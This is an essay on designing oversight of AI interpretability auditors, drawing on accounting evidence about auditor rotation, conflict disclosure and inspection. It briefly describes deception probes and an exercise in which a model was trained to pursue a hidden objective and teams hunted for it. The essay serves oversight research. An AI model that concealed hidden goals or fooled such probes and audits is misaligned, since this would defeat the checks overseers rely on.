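In August 2011 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB, 2011) asked for comments on limiting how long a firm could audit one company. Its chairman, James Doty, said any serious discussion had to consider "the fundamental conflict of the audit client paying the auditor". A term limit might reduce the pressure on auditors to protect a long relationship. The board's inspectors had also found hundreds of failed audits, according to the magazine CFO.

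Congress considered audit firm rotation after Enron and ordered a study. *Auditor tenure and rotation* (Lennox, 2014) quotes the study's conclusion that firm rotation "may not be the most efficient way" to strengthen independence.

The response in 2011 was hostile. *Audit Integrity and Job Protection Act* (2013), the House Committee on Financial Services' report on a bill to forbid the rule, counted more than 600 comments, 96% of them opposed to the rule. Nearly all the larger audit firms in the earlier study had estimated that a first-year audit would cost over 20% more than later ones. Disney wrote that only four firms could audit a company like itself. Procter & Gamble employed all four, one as auditor and three as consultants. It would therefore have to pick its next auditor one or two rotations ahead to give that firm time to end its conflicts of interest.

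Many of these comments came from companies that choose their own auditors, so the 96% is weak evidence about whether rotation works. But Procter & Gamble's problem was real, and it would be worse in a field with fewer auditors.

The House passed the bill by 321 votes to 62 in July 2013, the Journal of Accountancy reported. It never became law, but in February 2014 Doty told the SEC that the board was not actively working on term limits. The US proposal for firm rotation therefore ended without a trial that could have shown whether the critics were right.

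### Wirecard

EY audited the German payments company Wirecard from 2009. In June 2020 it refused to approve the 2019 accounts because it could not confirm the existence of €1.9bn supposedly held in trust at two banks in the Philippines. Both banks said Wirecard was not a customer. The company filed for insolvency a week after EY's refusal.

An investigator working for the German parliament concluded in 2021 that EY had missed signs of fraud and relied too heavily on what executives told it. For several years EY had reportedly accepted confirmations from a trustee instead of asking a bank directly. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator found that EY had breached its duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018, fined it €500,000, and barred it for two years from taking on new listed companies and other public-interest clients. These criticisms concern the evidence EY accepted, and an auditor can accept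 bad evidence in its first year too.

A strict ten-year limit would hardly have helped. It would have removed EY after the 2018 accounts, so a new firm would have started with the audit in which EY exposed the gap. EY had also replaced some of the partners who signed its opinions, but their successors did not find the fraud sooner.

The better argument for rotation comes from KPMG's investigation of Wirecard, whose supervisory board hired the firm in October 2019 to look into press allegations. Six months later, KPMG reported that it could not establish whether revenue from Wirecard's outside partners, which EY had approved for years, was genuine. But KPMG was investigating specific allegations, which an ordinary new auditor would not have been hired to do. Germany still tightened its rules with a 2021 law that abolished the extensions beyond ten years and cut the limit for lead partners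 from seven years to five.

### Carillion

KPMG audited Carillion, a British construction and outsourcing company, for 19 years, from the company's creation in 1999 until it collapsed in January 2018 with liabilities of about £7bn. KPMG never gave a qualified opinion, which is one that records a reservation about the accounts. In March 2017 it approved accounts showing a profit, and four months later Carillion wrote £845m off the value of its contracts.

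Two parliamentary committees reported in 2018 that KPMG had failed to challenge Carillion's aggressive accounting judgements and was therefore complicit in them. In 2023 the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, fined KPMG £21m after finding that its auditors had not gathered enough evidence or responded to signs that Carillion's core business was losing money.

KPMG earned £29m from the audits, or about £1.5m a year, a tiny share of its UK revenue of more than £2bn. Fear of losing the fee is therefore a weak explanation for the firm as a whole, though it may have mattered to the partner in charge. Familiarity is a more likely explanation, because estimating the profit on a half-finished hospital takes judgement, and an auditor who accepted an optimistic estimate last year has a reason to accept it again.

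Firm rotation would probably have helped more at Carillion than at Wirecard, because a new firm would have had to make its own estimates. Changing the lead partner was not enough, as the lead changed between the 2013 and 2014 audits and the regulator penalised both partners. If the EU's limit had applied from the start, KPMG would have had to leave in 2009 unless it won a new tender, in which case it could have stayed for all 19 years.

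By the end, Carillion would also have struggled to find a replacement auditor. Deloitte was its internal auditor and EY was advising on its rescue. When the company failed, the official in charge of the liquidation appointed PwC to help because the other three large firms had conflicts, although PwC had also worked for Carillion.

Neither case shows that long service causes capture. EY had been at Wirecard for a decade when it refused to sign, and thousands of companies with long-serving auditors never collapse. To learn what rotation does, we need to compare many companies.

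### Firm rotation in Italy and Korea

Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since 1975. Originally a firm served up to three terms of three years, and the client could replace it after each term.

Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, used Italian data on fees and hours. Incoming firms worked 17% more hours than normal in their first year and charged 16% less, so they earned about 28% less per hour. Their later fees more than made up for the discount. This is the low-balling that DeAngelo described, and it recurs at every rotation. Outgoing firms charged 7% more in their final year without working less. The quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a rotation than in later years, and the researchers concluded that the Italian evidence did not support mandatory rotation.

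In a second study, *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta examined how auditors' behaviour changed as the nine-year limit approached, using 1,184 yearly observations from 171 companies between 1985 and 2004. They measured abnormal working capital, the part that a company's sales and its past ratio of working capital to sales do not explain. This fell by an average of 1.2% of sales between the first term and the third. They took the fall as a sign of stricter auditing, because in the third term an auditor no longer has a reappointment to win.

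Both studies found better results late in an auditor's stay but explained them differently. If auditors improve because they learn about the client, limiting their stay does harm. But if they improve because the client can no longer reappoint them, reappointment should be ruled out from the start. Auditors should gain much of the benefit of learning by their fourth year, yet a simple comparison showed no significant difference between the first and second terms. Because cautious accounts are not always accurate, this only slightly favours the reappointment explanation.

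Auditors also need time to learn about a client. Of the Italian audit partners whom the stock exchange regulator suspended between 1992 and 2004, 58% were in their firm's first three years with the client, although only 39% of the study's observations came from the first three years of an engagement.

From 2006 to 2010, South Korea required companies to change audit firms every six years (Choi, Lim and Mali, 2017, *Mandatory audit firm rotation and Big4 effect on audit quality*). *The Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation on Audit Quality* (Kwon, Lim and Simnett, 2014) compared forced changes of audit firm with long engagements before the rule and with voluntary changes after it. Abnormal discretionary accruals did not differ significantly in either comparison. Companies forced to change paid higher fees than before the rule, but fees and hours also rose at companies that had not been forced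 to change, so the rule may have raised costs beyond those of the rotations themselves.

Accruals may not reflect everything a new auditor does. Another paper called *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* found that Korean audit firms newly appointed under rotation were more likely to give a financially distressed client its first going-concern warning. This is evidence for the value of a fresh look, though a new auditor might also issue more warnings because it knows the company less well.

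Under a different system that Korea has used since 2019, a company chooses its own auditor for six years, and then the regulator appoints one for three. Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?*, found better financial reporting under this system, judged mainly by how much companies smoothed their earnings. The client loses both the old auditor and the right to choose the new one, so the study can't show that rotation alone caused the improvement. The result fits the evidence from Gujarat, where auditors became more honest after factories could no longer choose them.

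### Changing only the lead partner

The most direct evidence on partner rotation comes from China. *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) uses data on audit adjustments, the corrections that auditors make to a company's draft accounts before publication. Most researchers see only the published accounts and have to guess what the auditor changed. Adjustments were more frequent in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. This suggests that partners check more carefully when a colleague is about to see their work, and that new partners notice errors their predecessors missed.

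Researchers could collect the same kind of data in interpretability if developers gave auditors a dated draft of each claim before the review. Comparing the drafts with the published versions would show whether a new lead auditor got more claims corrected than the previous one.

US results are less encouraging. CPA Practice Advisor (2020) describes a study of 2,385 mandatory partner rotations between 2008 and 2014 at clients of the six largest firms. On average, audit quality was unrelated to how long the partner had served, except that companies announced more corrections of past accounts in the first two years after a rotation. New partners may have been finding their predecessors' mistakes, which would be a benefit of rotation even though it looks like a decline in audit quality.

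In 2006, Italy added a six-year limit for audit partners to its nine-year limit for audit firms, which allows the two kinds of rotation to be compared. *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality Under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* (Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio, 2020) covers the years to 2012. Its measures of earnings manipulation fell by 26% to 36% when the partner changed, but changing the firm as well brought no further improvement. Investors also seemed to find earnings less informative after a change of firm.

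Horton and colleagues point out that the partner limit may work only because the firm limit exists, which weakens what looks like a strong case for rotating only the person. A partner who finds a colleague's old mistake may prefer to leave it alone, because correcting it can embarrass the firm. Hiding the mistake is riskier if a rival firm will soon inherit the files. The US has no firm limit, and studies there have found little benefit from partner rotation. This fits the explanation, although the two countries differ in many other ways.

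### How a time limit changes the incentives

The quasi-rent calculation shows why the end of a term matters so much. In the earlier example, hiding a fault had an expected cost of $0.5m for an auditor with $5m to lose, and reporting it cost $0.3m for every year of income at stake. In a five-year term that the developer can cut short, the cost of reporting a fault falls each year because fewer years of income remain at stake.

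| Year of the term | Years of income still to lose | Expected cost of candour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | $1.2m |
| 2 | 3 | $0.9m |
| 3 | 2 | $0.6m |
| 4 | 1 | $0.3m |
| 5 | 0 | $0 |

An auditor is financially better off reporting a fault than hiding it only in years four and five. If the auditor knows that a successor will re-examine its work, and this doubles the chance of discovery to 20%, the expected cost of hiding a fault is $1m. The auditor is then better off reporting it from year two. If the developer can neither end the term early nor renew it, reporting a fault costs the auditor nothing in any year, so this change encourages candour more than the time limit itself does.

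The calculation leaves out that an auditor who must leave one client has to find another. In an accounting firm, partners may spend the last year looking for new business when they should be auditing. An interpretability auditor would have only a handful of other developers to turn to, and they might prefer an auditor known to be lenient. A rotation rule could then make the auditor less dependent on its current client but more anxious to please the whole industry. This problem largely disappears if someone other than the developers makes the next appointment.

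### Learning a developer's systems

Rotation loses some of the old auditor's knowledge. Richard Hatfield, an accounting researcher, estimated in Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011) that a new partner takes two to three years to get up to speed and a new firm perhaps a year longer. A new interpretability auditor has to learn the model's architecture, the developer's tools for recording activations, a large private codebase, and which engineers can explain design choices such as why a probe uses layer 30.

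Nobody has measured how long an auditor takes to learn a developer's work. If it takes six months, an auditor on a one-year term spends half its time learning, while one on a three-year term spends a sixth. An embedded evaluator may learn faster than a visiting accountant because it can ask questions every day, but daily contact also makes it familiar with the developer's staff sooner.

Some of this knowledge goes out of date whether or not the auditor is replaced. A catalogue of one model's features may be of little use for the next, and a new architecture can make a familiar tool useless. Knowledge of the codebase and the team's habits lasts longer. Rotation therefore loses less knowledge than it would if the model never changed, but the loss is not negligible.

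A ten-year limit would be far too long for auditors of interpretability work. A developer that replaces its main model every four months releases nine models in three years, while an Italian firm auditing yearly accounts takes nine years to audit nine sets. A limit of three or four years would give an auditor time to use what it has learned and still let a successor check its work while people remember the models.

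Audit results are also hard to compare when the auditor and the model change at the same time. If the old auditor found that a probe caught 95% of lies on the old model, and the new auditor finds that it catches 80% on the new one, readers can't tell whether the probe got worse or the new auditor is stricter. Both auditors should therefore test the probe on at least one model in common, using the same answers and threshold, before the old auditor leaves.

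### When only two auditors are eligible

Rotation also requires other eligible auditors. If ties to a developer disqualify two of its four possible auditors, only the other two, A and B, can do the review. If each serves a three-year term, A returns as soon as B's term ends.

If an auditor must also stay away for a fixed gap, the numbers may not work at all. With k eligible auditors, a term of T years and a gap of G years, someone is always available only if

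(k − 1) × T ≥ G.

With all four auditors, three-year terms and the EU's four-year gap, the left side is 9, which is more than enough. With only two auditors, it is 3, so the developer would have no eligible auditor for one year in every cycle. The developer would have to lengthen the term to four years or shorten the gap.

Alternation also weakens both benefits that rotation should bring. A still has something to lose in its last year, because it expects another three years of income later. B knows that A will eventually examine its work, just as B has examined A's. This may keep both careful, or they may learn to treat each other's mistakes leniently without ever discussing it. Readers would then take the two auditors' agreement as reassurance.

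Theory and evidence conflict on whether rotation suits such a small market. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta cite a 2002 model by Gietzmann and Sen in which mandatory rotation is worth its cost only where a few clients are very important to the auditor, which describes interpretability well. But data from China suggest the opposite for partner rotation. *Mandatory audit partner rotation, audit market concentration, and audit quality* (Bandyopadhyay, Chen and Yu, 2014) examines 273 listed companies and finds that audits improved in the three years after a partner rotation, except where legal institutions were stronger or a few large firms dominated the market. Neither result settles the matter for interpretability, which is short of both clients and auditors, because the model addresses only dependence on clients and the study only competition among auditors.

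Procter & Gamble's complaint applies here too. B must stay free of disqualifying ties during A's term, so it has to turn down three years of consulting work from the developer for an appointment it might not get. If no one pays B to stay available, it may take the consulting work and leave A as the only candidate. Paying B to repeat a few of A's measurements each year would keep it independent and familiar with the systems.

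### Four ways to limit an auditor's stay

Developers and regulators have options besides keeping one auditor indefinitely or replacing the auditor every few years. The table compares four arrangements, which can be combined.

| Arrangement | What it improves | Main weakness | Eligible organisations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lead every few years | Personal familiarity | The organisation still wants to keep its access | One |
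| Overlapping terms | Loss of knowledge | Old staff can pass on their assumptions | One, or two if the organisation changes |
| Joint audit | The chance that one auditor exposes the other's mistake | Cost, and the temptation to divide the work | Two at a time |
| Single fixed term | Pressure to win renewal | A poor auditor is hard to remove | Two over time |

Rotating the lead is cheap and needs no second organisation, so any auditor can start now. METR, for example, could limit anyone to two years leading its embedded team at Anthropic. The evidence from China suggests that reviews would be most careful in a lead's first and last years. Rotation has limits, though, because two successive partners at the same firm failed in their audits of Carillion.

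Overlapping terms make a change of auditors less disruptive. EU law already requires audit firms to rotate their senior staff gradually, person by person. A team of six could replace two people a year, so that everyone stays for three years and four members always have at least a year's experience. The new lead could join several months before the old one leaves. The limits on people and organisations also need to fit together. In Italy, a firm may now stay nine years and a partner seven, which can leave the second partner only two. *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality* (2026), which studies this situation, predicts that partners with so little time will put less effort into learning about the client. A four-year term split evenly between two leads avoids a shortened second term.

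In a **joint audit**, two organisations examine the same claims and sign one report. France has long required this of listed companies that publish group accounts. If each auditor has a 30% chance of missing a faulty threshold, and their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is only 9%. But auditors who want to save money will split the work, with one checking the probes and the other checking the features. Then only one of them checks the threshold, and the chance of missing it goes back to 30%. A joint audit is worth paying for only if both organisations test the most important claims separately and record their results before comparing them.

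Staggered terms suit joint audits because one auditor always knows the systems when the other is new. But with only two eligible organisations, a permanent joint audit occupies both, leaving no independent organisation to check their report or replace either auditor. The developer could use joint audits for a few claims on which a release depends and have one auditor review the rest.

A **single fixed term** that nobody can renew and the developer cannot cut short most directly addresses the auditor's fear of losing access. Italy adopted this system in 2006, when it replaced three renewable terms with one nine-year term. In effect, every year became like the last term under the old system, when Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta found the most cautious accounts. Their data end in 2004, so they do not show whether auditors guaranteed nine years are as cautious as those in their final three years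 under the old system.

An auditor with a guaranteed term can also become lazy. In the Italian fee study, outgoing firms kept up their effort in the final year, which is mildly reassuring, but they still had other clients to impress. The body that appoints the auditor, not the developer, should therefore be able to remove it for poor work. The appointing body should also fix the fee for the whole term at the start, so that the auditor can't underbid to win the appointment and raise its price later.

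If a developer has two eligible auditors, A and B, the most sensible arrangement is probably a single four-year term for A, with a change of lead after two years, followed by a four-year term for B. This meets a required four-year gap if A has to return, but A may never need to, because the field will have had eight years to produce other candidates. An organisation with no track record should start with a shorter term, and the appointing body should decide whether to extend it.

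### Handing over the work

When an EU company changes auditors, the old firm must give the new one access to its past reports to the company's audit committee. An interpretability auditor should also hand over its code, test cases, thresholds and recorded activations, along with a list of requests the developer refused and any unresolved disagreements. The contract has to permit this from the beginning, or the developer could use confidentiality to make each new auditor start from nothing.

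A complete file can also undermine the fresh look that rotation is meant to provide. An auditor who reads that its predecessor accepted the "flattery" label will find it harder to notice that the feature responds to sincere praise. The new auditor should first get the tools and data, then independently label a sample of features and test the main probe before reading its predecessor's conclusions.

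## Disclosing conflicts and inspecting the auditors' work

A successor may not see an auditor's files for years, but readers have to decide whether to trust a report when it comes out. The easiest way to help them is for the auditor to state its ties to the developer in the report. This takes a few hours and excludes nobody from the small pool of auditors. But *Audit Cards* (2025), which analysed published AI evaluation reports, found that most left out the auditors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

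### What a usable statement contains

METR's (2026) summary of its tests on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 opens with a short note on independence. According to the note, METR worked under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The note does not identify any changes Anthropic made. A fuller statement would cover six subjects.

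| Subject | What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Amounts and share of income, including free compute and expected renewals | The developer gives us model use worth $2m, 17% of our income, and will decide in March whether to continue |
| Investments | Holdings of the auditor, its staff, their close relatives and its main donors, in the developer or its competitors | The lead reviewer's sister owns $200,000 of the developer's shares |
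| Employment | Jobs and consulting in the past four years, and any job talks | One of our five reviewers left the developer 14 months ago |
| Joint research | Shared papers and tools that bear on the claims | Two reviewers helped invent this kind of probe |
| Redactions | What the developer removed, and whether the findings depend on it | The developer removed two graphs, which do not affect the 73% catch rate |
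| Refused requests | What the auditor asked for, why, and the developer's reason for refusing | We asked for activations from layer 30 to test another threshold, and the developer cited security |

Disclosures of funding are more useful when they state amounts, because "some support from industry" could mean 1% of an auditor's income or 60%. METR's table of the evidence from Anthropic that it could and could not discuss is a good model for disclosing redactions. But METR warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even with a disclosure statement, readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

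### AEF-1 and Transluce's policy

The closest thing to a common standard is AEF-1, published in December 2025 by the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises its operating conditions. An evaluator needs technical access (at least the ability to question the model without restriction, and ideally access to its internals), enough compute and time, and freedom to choose its methods and present its results.

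AEF-1 also prohibits the developer from exercising organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose the conflicts relevant to each evaluation, using a checklist of specific questions. A later open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), goes further and calls for embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with frontier companies and to take no payment that depends on their findings.

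Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* is meant to satisfy the requirement for a published policy. Transluce refuses money that would give a funder editorial control or put a line of research off limits. It promises to disclose free resources such as compute credits and to say whether a developer paid for an evaluation. So far, no developer has paid for one. In 2025, unrestricted donations from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees made up 6% of its revenue, and those from Anthropic employees made up 32%. It received nothing from either company.

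These figures are more useful than a general assurance. The 32% is over twice the share that accountants' ethics rules allow from one client before safeguards apply, and METR would have refused the money. But a group of employees can't threaten to leave the way a client can, unless two or three people gave most of the money. If the employees' holdings are mainly Anthropic shares, a finding that lowered the share price would also reduce what they could give next year. To judge how much the 32% matters, a reader would need to know how many large donors there are and what they own.

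Transluce will also use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, it founded and chairs the Forum, so its compliance means less than compliance with a standard someone else had written. The same is true of its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which follows another AEF-1 requirement by setting rules for telling developers about vulnerabilities before telling the public. These rules are still useful because they leave less room to bargain over when to publish a damaging finding.

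Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds several gaps in AEF-1. One checklist question covers whether staff work for the developer or a direct competitor during the evaluation, but not whether they left one last month or have a job offer from one. The journal PNAS counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. AEF-1 also forbids control by the developer under review but not by its competitors. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology treat ties to a competing company as relevant, and let a panel member with such ties join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

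One of Bak-Coleman's examples is METR's assessment of Anthropic in October 2026. One evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the correct answer to the badly chosen question about simultaneous employment was still "No". METR disclosed the talks anyway, which is how Bak-Coleman learned of them. AEF-1's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts arguably covers such talks, but an evaluator who wanted to hide them could answer the checklist truthfully without mentioning them. Adding questions about the past four years, job talks, siblings' shares and donors' holdings would close most of these gaps. The evaluator discussing a job should still have left the review, since disclosing the talks doesn't remove the incentive to favor Anthropic.

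### Why disclosure is not enough

Disclosure can even make advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had students estimate the value of coins in six jars. The estimators saw the jars briefly from a distance and earned more for accurate guesses. Each received suggestions from an adviser who had examined the jars closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, while others earned more if it was high. Some estimators with conflicted advisers learned of the conflict.

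| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimate | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| High estimate, not disclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| High estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Disclosure made the estimators more sceptical. Their estimates were $3.35 below the advice when they didn't know about the conflict and $6.02 below it when they did. But disclosure also raised the advice by $4, which was more than the extra discount of $2.67, so the estimates went up. Estimators earned less with disclosure and their advisers earned more. Advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, or felt free to exaggerate because they had given fair warning.

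The participants were students who met once and had no professional duty or reputation to protect, and later studies suggest the result is less general. Church and Kuang (2009) found in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* that disclosure worked better when the people receiving advice could punish a biased adviser. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict. Those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, and their advice improved. An auditor that had to publish the amount of a developer's gift might similarly decline it.

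Expert readers don't necessarily correct for conflicts either. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial at a medical journal with 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts. Giving reviewers the authors' disclosures did not significantly change their ratings of the papers. The reviewers may have ignored the disclosures or not known how far to adjust. Someone has to check the auditor's work itself, because nobody knows how many percentage points to take off a probe's catch rate when the auditor gets 17% of its income from the developer.

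### How US inspectors check audits

In financial auditing, the PCAOB inspects auditors' work. Every year it inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and it inspects other firms at least every three years. Its inspectors choose audits mainly by risk, with some at random, and concentrate on the most difficult parts. They read the files, which firms must keep for seven years, and question the people who did the work. They check whether the evidence in the file was enough to support the auditor's opinion, without repeating the whole audit.

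The inspectors found at least one serious deficiency in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. These rates overstate the problem across all audits, because inspectors look for risky ones. A deficiency means that the auditor signed without enough evidence, though the accounts may still have been correct.

The best evidence that inspections help comes from foreign companies listed in the United States, because some governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect their auditors. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection issued more going-concern warnings and reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began, which makes other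 differences between the countries a less likely explanation. The possibility of an inspection may therefore be enough to change behaviour.

*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings announcements after the inspection regime began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. The published inspection reports have been less useful for choosing an auditor. *Auditing the auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found that companies did not seem to treat the reports as informative about audit quality. One reason may be that the PCAOB keeps its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. The reports also don't name the companies whose audits were deficient.

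Inspection can reduce the number of auditors too. *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after the 2002 reforms, and that they tended to be worse than those who stayed. Interpretability has too few auditors to lose that many, so early inspections should lead to training and repeated work before they lead to bans. Inspectors must also keep secret which audits they will examine, since KPMG altered its records after learning this in advance.

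### An inspector for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also want AI companies, donors, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of audit quality, which could start without a law. Several of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce. They know the work well, but their employers would be among the organisations inspected, so others should make the final decision on the standards.

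The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit evaluators and provide funding. Combining the two roles could make evaluators independent of developers. But a body that funds an auditor has a reason to overlook the auditor's failures, because they would reflect badly on its decision to fund that auditor. Separate staff should inspect the auditors' work and publish the results without approval from those who award the money.

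Inspectors of interpretability work could catch many errors even without settled rules for what counts as a deception feature. If the auditor's file contains the probe's score for every token, the correct label for every answer and the threshold, an inspector can recompute the catch rate on an ordinary laptop without access to the model. This would show whether the auditor had averaged the scores as described, but not whether the scores came from the right model or the test answers were representative.

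### Grading independence

An inspector also needs a way to describe how independent a review was. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade reviews from 0 to 3 on control of the auditor, shared technology and evidence, and use the lowest of the three as the overall grade. Suppose a firm that the developer pays re-runs a deception probe using its own tools and another company's AI model, but takes its data from the developer's ordinary logs. Its grades are 2, 2 and 1, so the review gets a 1. If a regulator appointed and paid the firm, the first grade would rise to 3, but the overall grade would still be 1 because the developer could still have changed the logs.

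The argument for taking the lowest grade is that one weak point is enough to let someone get a good report they don't deserve. Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate this with a model of audits of AI agents that covers four kinds of fault. For the kind it handles worst, an outside firm that relies on the same AI model as the agent finds and reports 8.9% of the faults the agent missed. An internal team with different technology and tamper-proof records finds and reports 51.6%.

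Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that these percentages follow from values they chose. They assume that a firm paid by the audited company reports 90% of the faults it finds, compared with 60% for an internal team. In Gujarat, auditors working for the factories reported only about an eighth as many plants over the particulate limit as the back-checks found. If a paid firm reported only an eighth of the faults it found, the best arrangement in the model that relies on such a firm would drop from 77.3% to about 11%. Shared technology may still matter as much as they suggest, but their model is not evidence that it matters more than who pays the auditor.

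They also found that arrangements with an overall grade of 1 ranged from 0% to 51.6% in the worst case. An auditor should therefore publish all three grades and the reason for each.

### Five checks on an interpretability review

Most of these checks could begin before anyone sets up an inspection body.

**Registering tests and pass marks.** The auditor deposits its plan with an outside body before seeing any results. If the plan contains secret test cases, the auditor can publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file, and reveal the plan later. The report should list separately any tests the auditor added after seeing the model. Medicine offers some evidence that registering plans in advance restrains researchers. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large heart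 disease trials. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance. Other changes in medicine may explain part of the fall.

A second team can check the first auditor's labels by labelling a random sample of features blind, seeing the texts that activate each feature but not the first team's labels. Someone other than the developer or first auditor draws the sample. A third person then puts each team's labels through the same prediction test as the "flattery" label. If the first team's labels fail this test for 30 of 200 features, the failure rate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 20%. The second team should also label every feature on which a safety claim depends, because there may be only a few and a random sample could miss them.

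*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson et al., 2012) shows why the blinding matters. It compared assessors who knew which treatment each patient had received with assessors in the same trials who did not. On average, those who knew exaggerated the odds ratio by 36%.

A high rate of agreement between two teams can be misleading because some of it may be due to chance. Suppose each team judges 90% of the developer's labels to be sound. Even if they choose at random, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of labels. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If the teams agree on 91% of labels, kappa is only (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

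**Planting known faults.** The body that appoints the auditor can insert mistakes into a copy of the material, such as a swapped feature label, a threshold set on the test data or a probe trained on random labels. It then counts how many the auditor reports. Of the five checks, only this one directly measures whether an auditor looks hard enough, because an auditor who avoids looking will miss planted faults as well as real ones.

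Anthropic has already run a similar exercise. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. The teams knew this was an exercise, which may have made them more thorough than usual. In *Crisis in drug testing*, Hansen, Caudill and Boone (1985) sent disguised samples to 13 laboratories that screened patients' urine for drugs. Some laboratories missed cocaine in every sample that contained it. The results suggested that laboratories took more care with samples they knew were tests.

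Organisers should tell auditors that they will plant some faults, but not which ones or when. An auditor who finds six of ten planted faults has an estimated detection rate of 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 26% to 88%, so organisers should combine results from several reviews before ranking auditors. Organisers must also remove every planted fault before anyone relies on the material.

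The auditor should place its code, test cases, thresholds, random seeds and probe scores in escrow with an outside body, which releases them only to an inspector or successor who needs to run the code again. The developer has to keep an unchanged copy of the model for as long as the escrow lasts, and a hash of the weights would confirm that the copy is unchanged. Charnock and colleagues warn that too much control by the developer over an evaluator's notes could undermine the assessment, so the developer should not hold the only copy of the auditor's records. A hash doesn't show that a record is complete. If the software stopped after 9,000 of 10,000 answers, the file's hash would still match. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore propose that each important record state whether the measurement finished, which cases it used, and which cases the auditor left out and why.

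**Publishing dissent.** METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is a good example of open disagreement with a developer. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Reviewers should be equally free to disagree with each other. The AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to let evaluators share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company staff. A reviewer who thinks colleagues judged a probe too generously could add a signed paragraph, which the organisation's directors may answer but not remove.

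### How much checking would change an auditor's decision?

Checks also raise the amount an auditor can expect to lose by hiding a fault. In the earlier example, an auditor with $5m at stake expected to lose $1.2m by reporting a fault but only $0.5m by hiding it. If checks raise the chance of discovery from 0.1 to 0.3, the expected loss from hiding the fault becomes 0.3 × $5m = $1.5m, which is more than the loss from reporting it. The two losses are equal when the chance is 0.24.

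Suppose a second team repeats a random share r of the measurements and catches a hidden fault with probability c when it repeats the right one. If the original 0.1 chance of discovery remains, the total chance is

0.1 + 0.9 × r × c.

When c is 0.8, repeating 20% of the measurements, the share used in Gujarat, gives a 0.244 chance of discovery, which is barely enough. Raising the chance to 0.3 requires repeating about 28%. Planted faults can have the same effect, because the organisers will always notice when an auditor hides one. If two in nine of the faults an auditor finds are planted, and the auditor can't tell which, the chance of discovery is also 0.3.

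None of this deters an auditor who believes the developer's excuse for a failed replication, though a second team may still find the mistake. The example also assumes that discovery costs the auditor $5m, but the auditor may lose almost nothing if the back-check report stays confidential.

### Who checks the checkers?

A second team can recompute a catch rate from stored scores without access to the model, but it needs access to repeat the measurement. If the developer can refuse that access, it can prevent the back-check. It could also admit only a team that hopes to become its next auditor, so the second team needs the same limits on money, jobs and shares as the first. The first auditor should not choose or pay the second team, because a team that depends on the first auditor for work has a reason to confirm that auditor's results.

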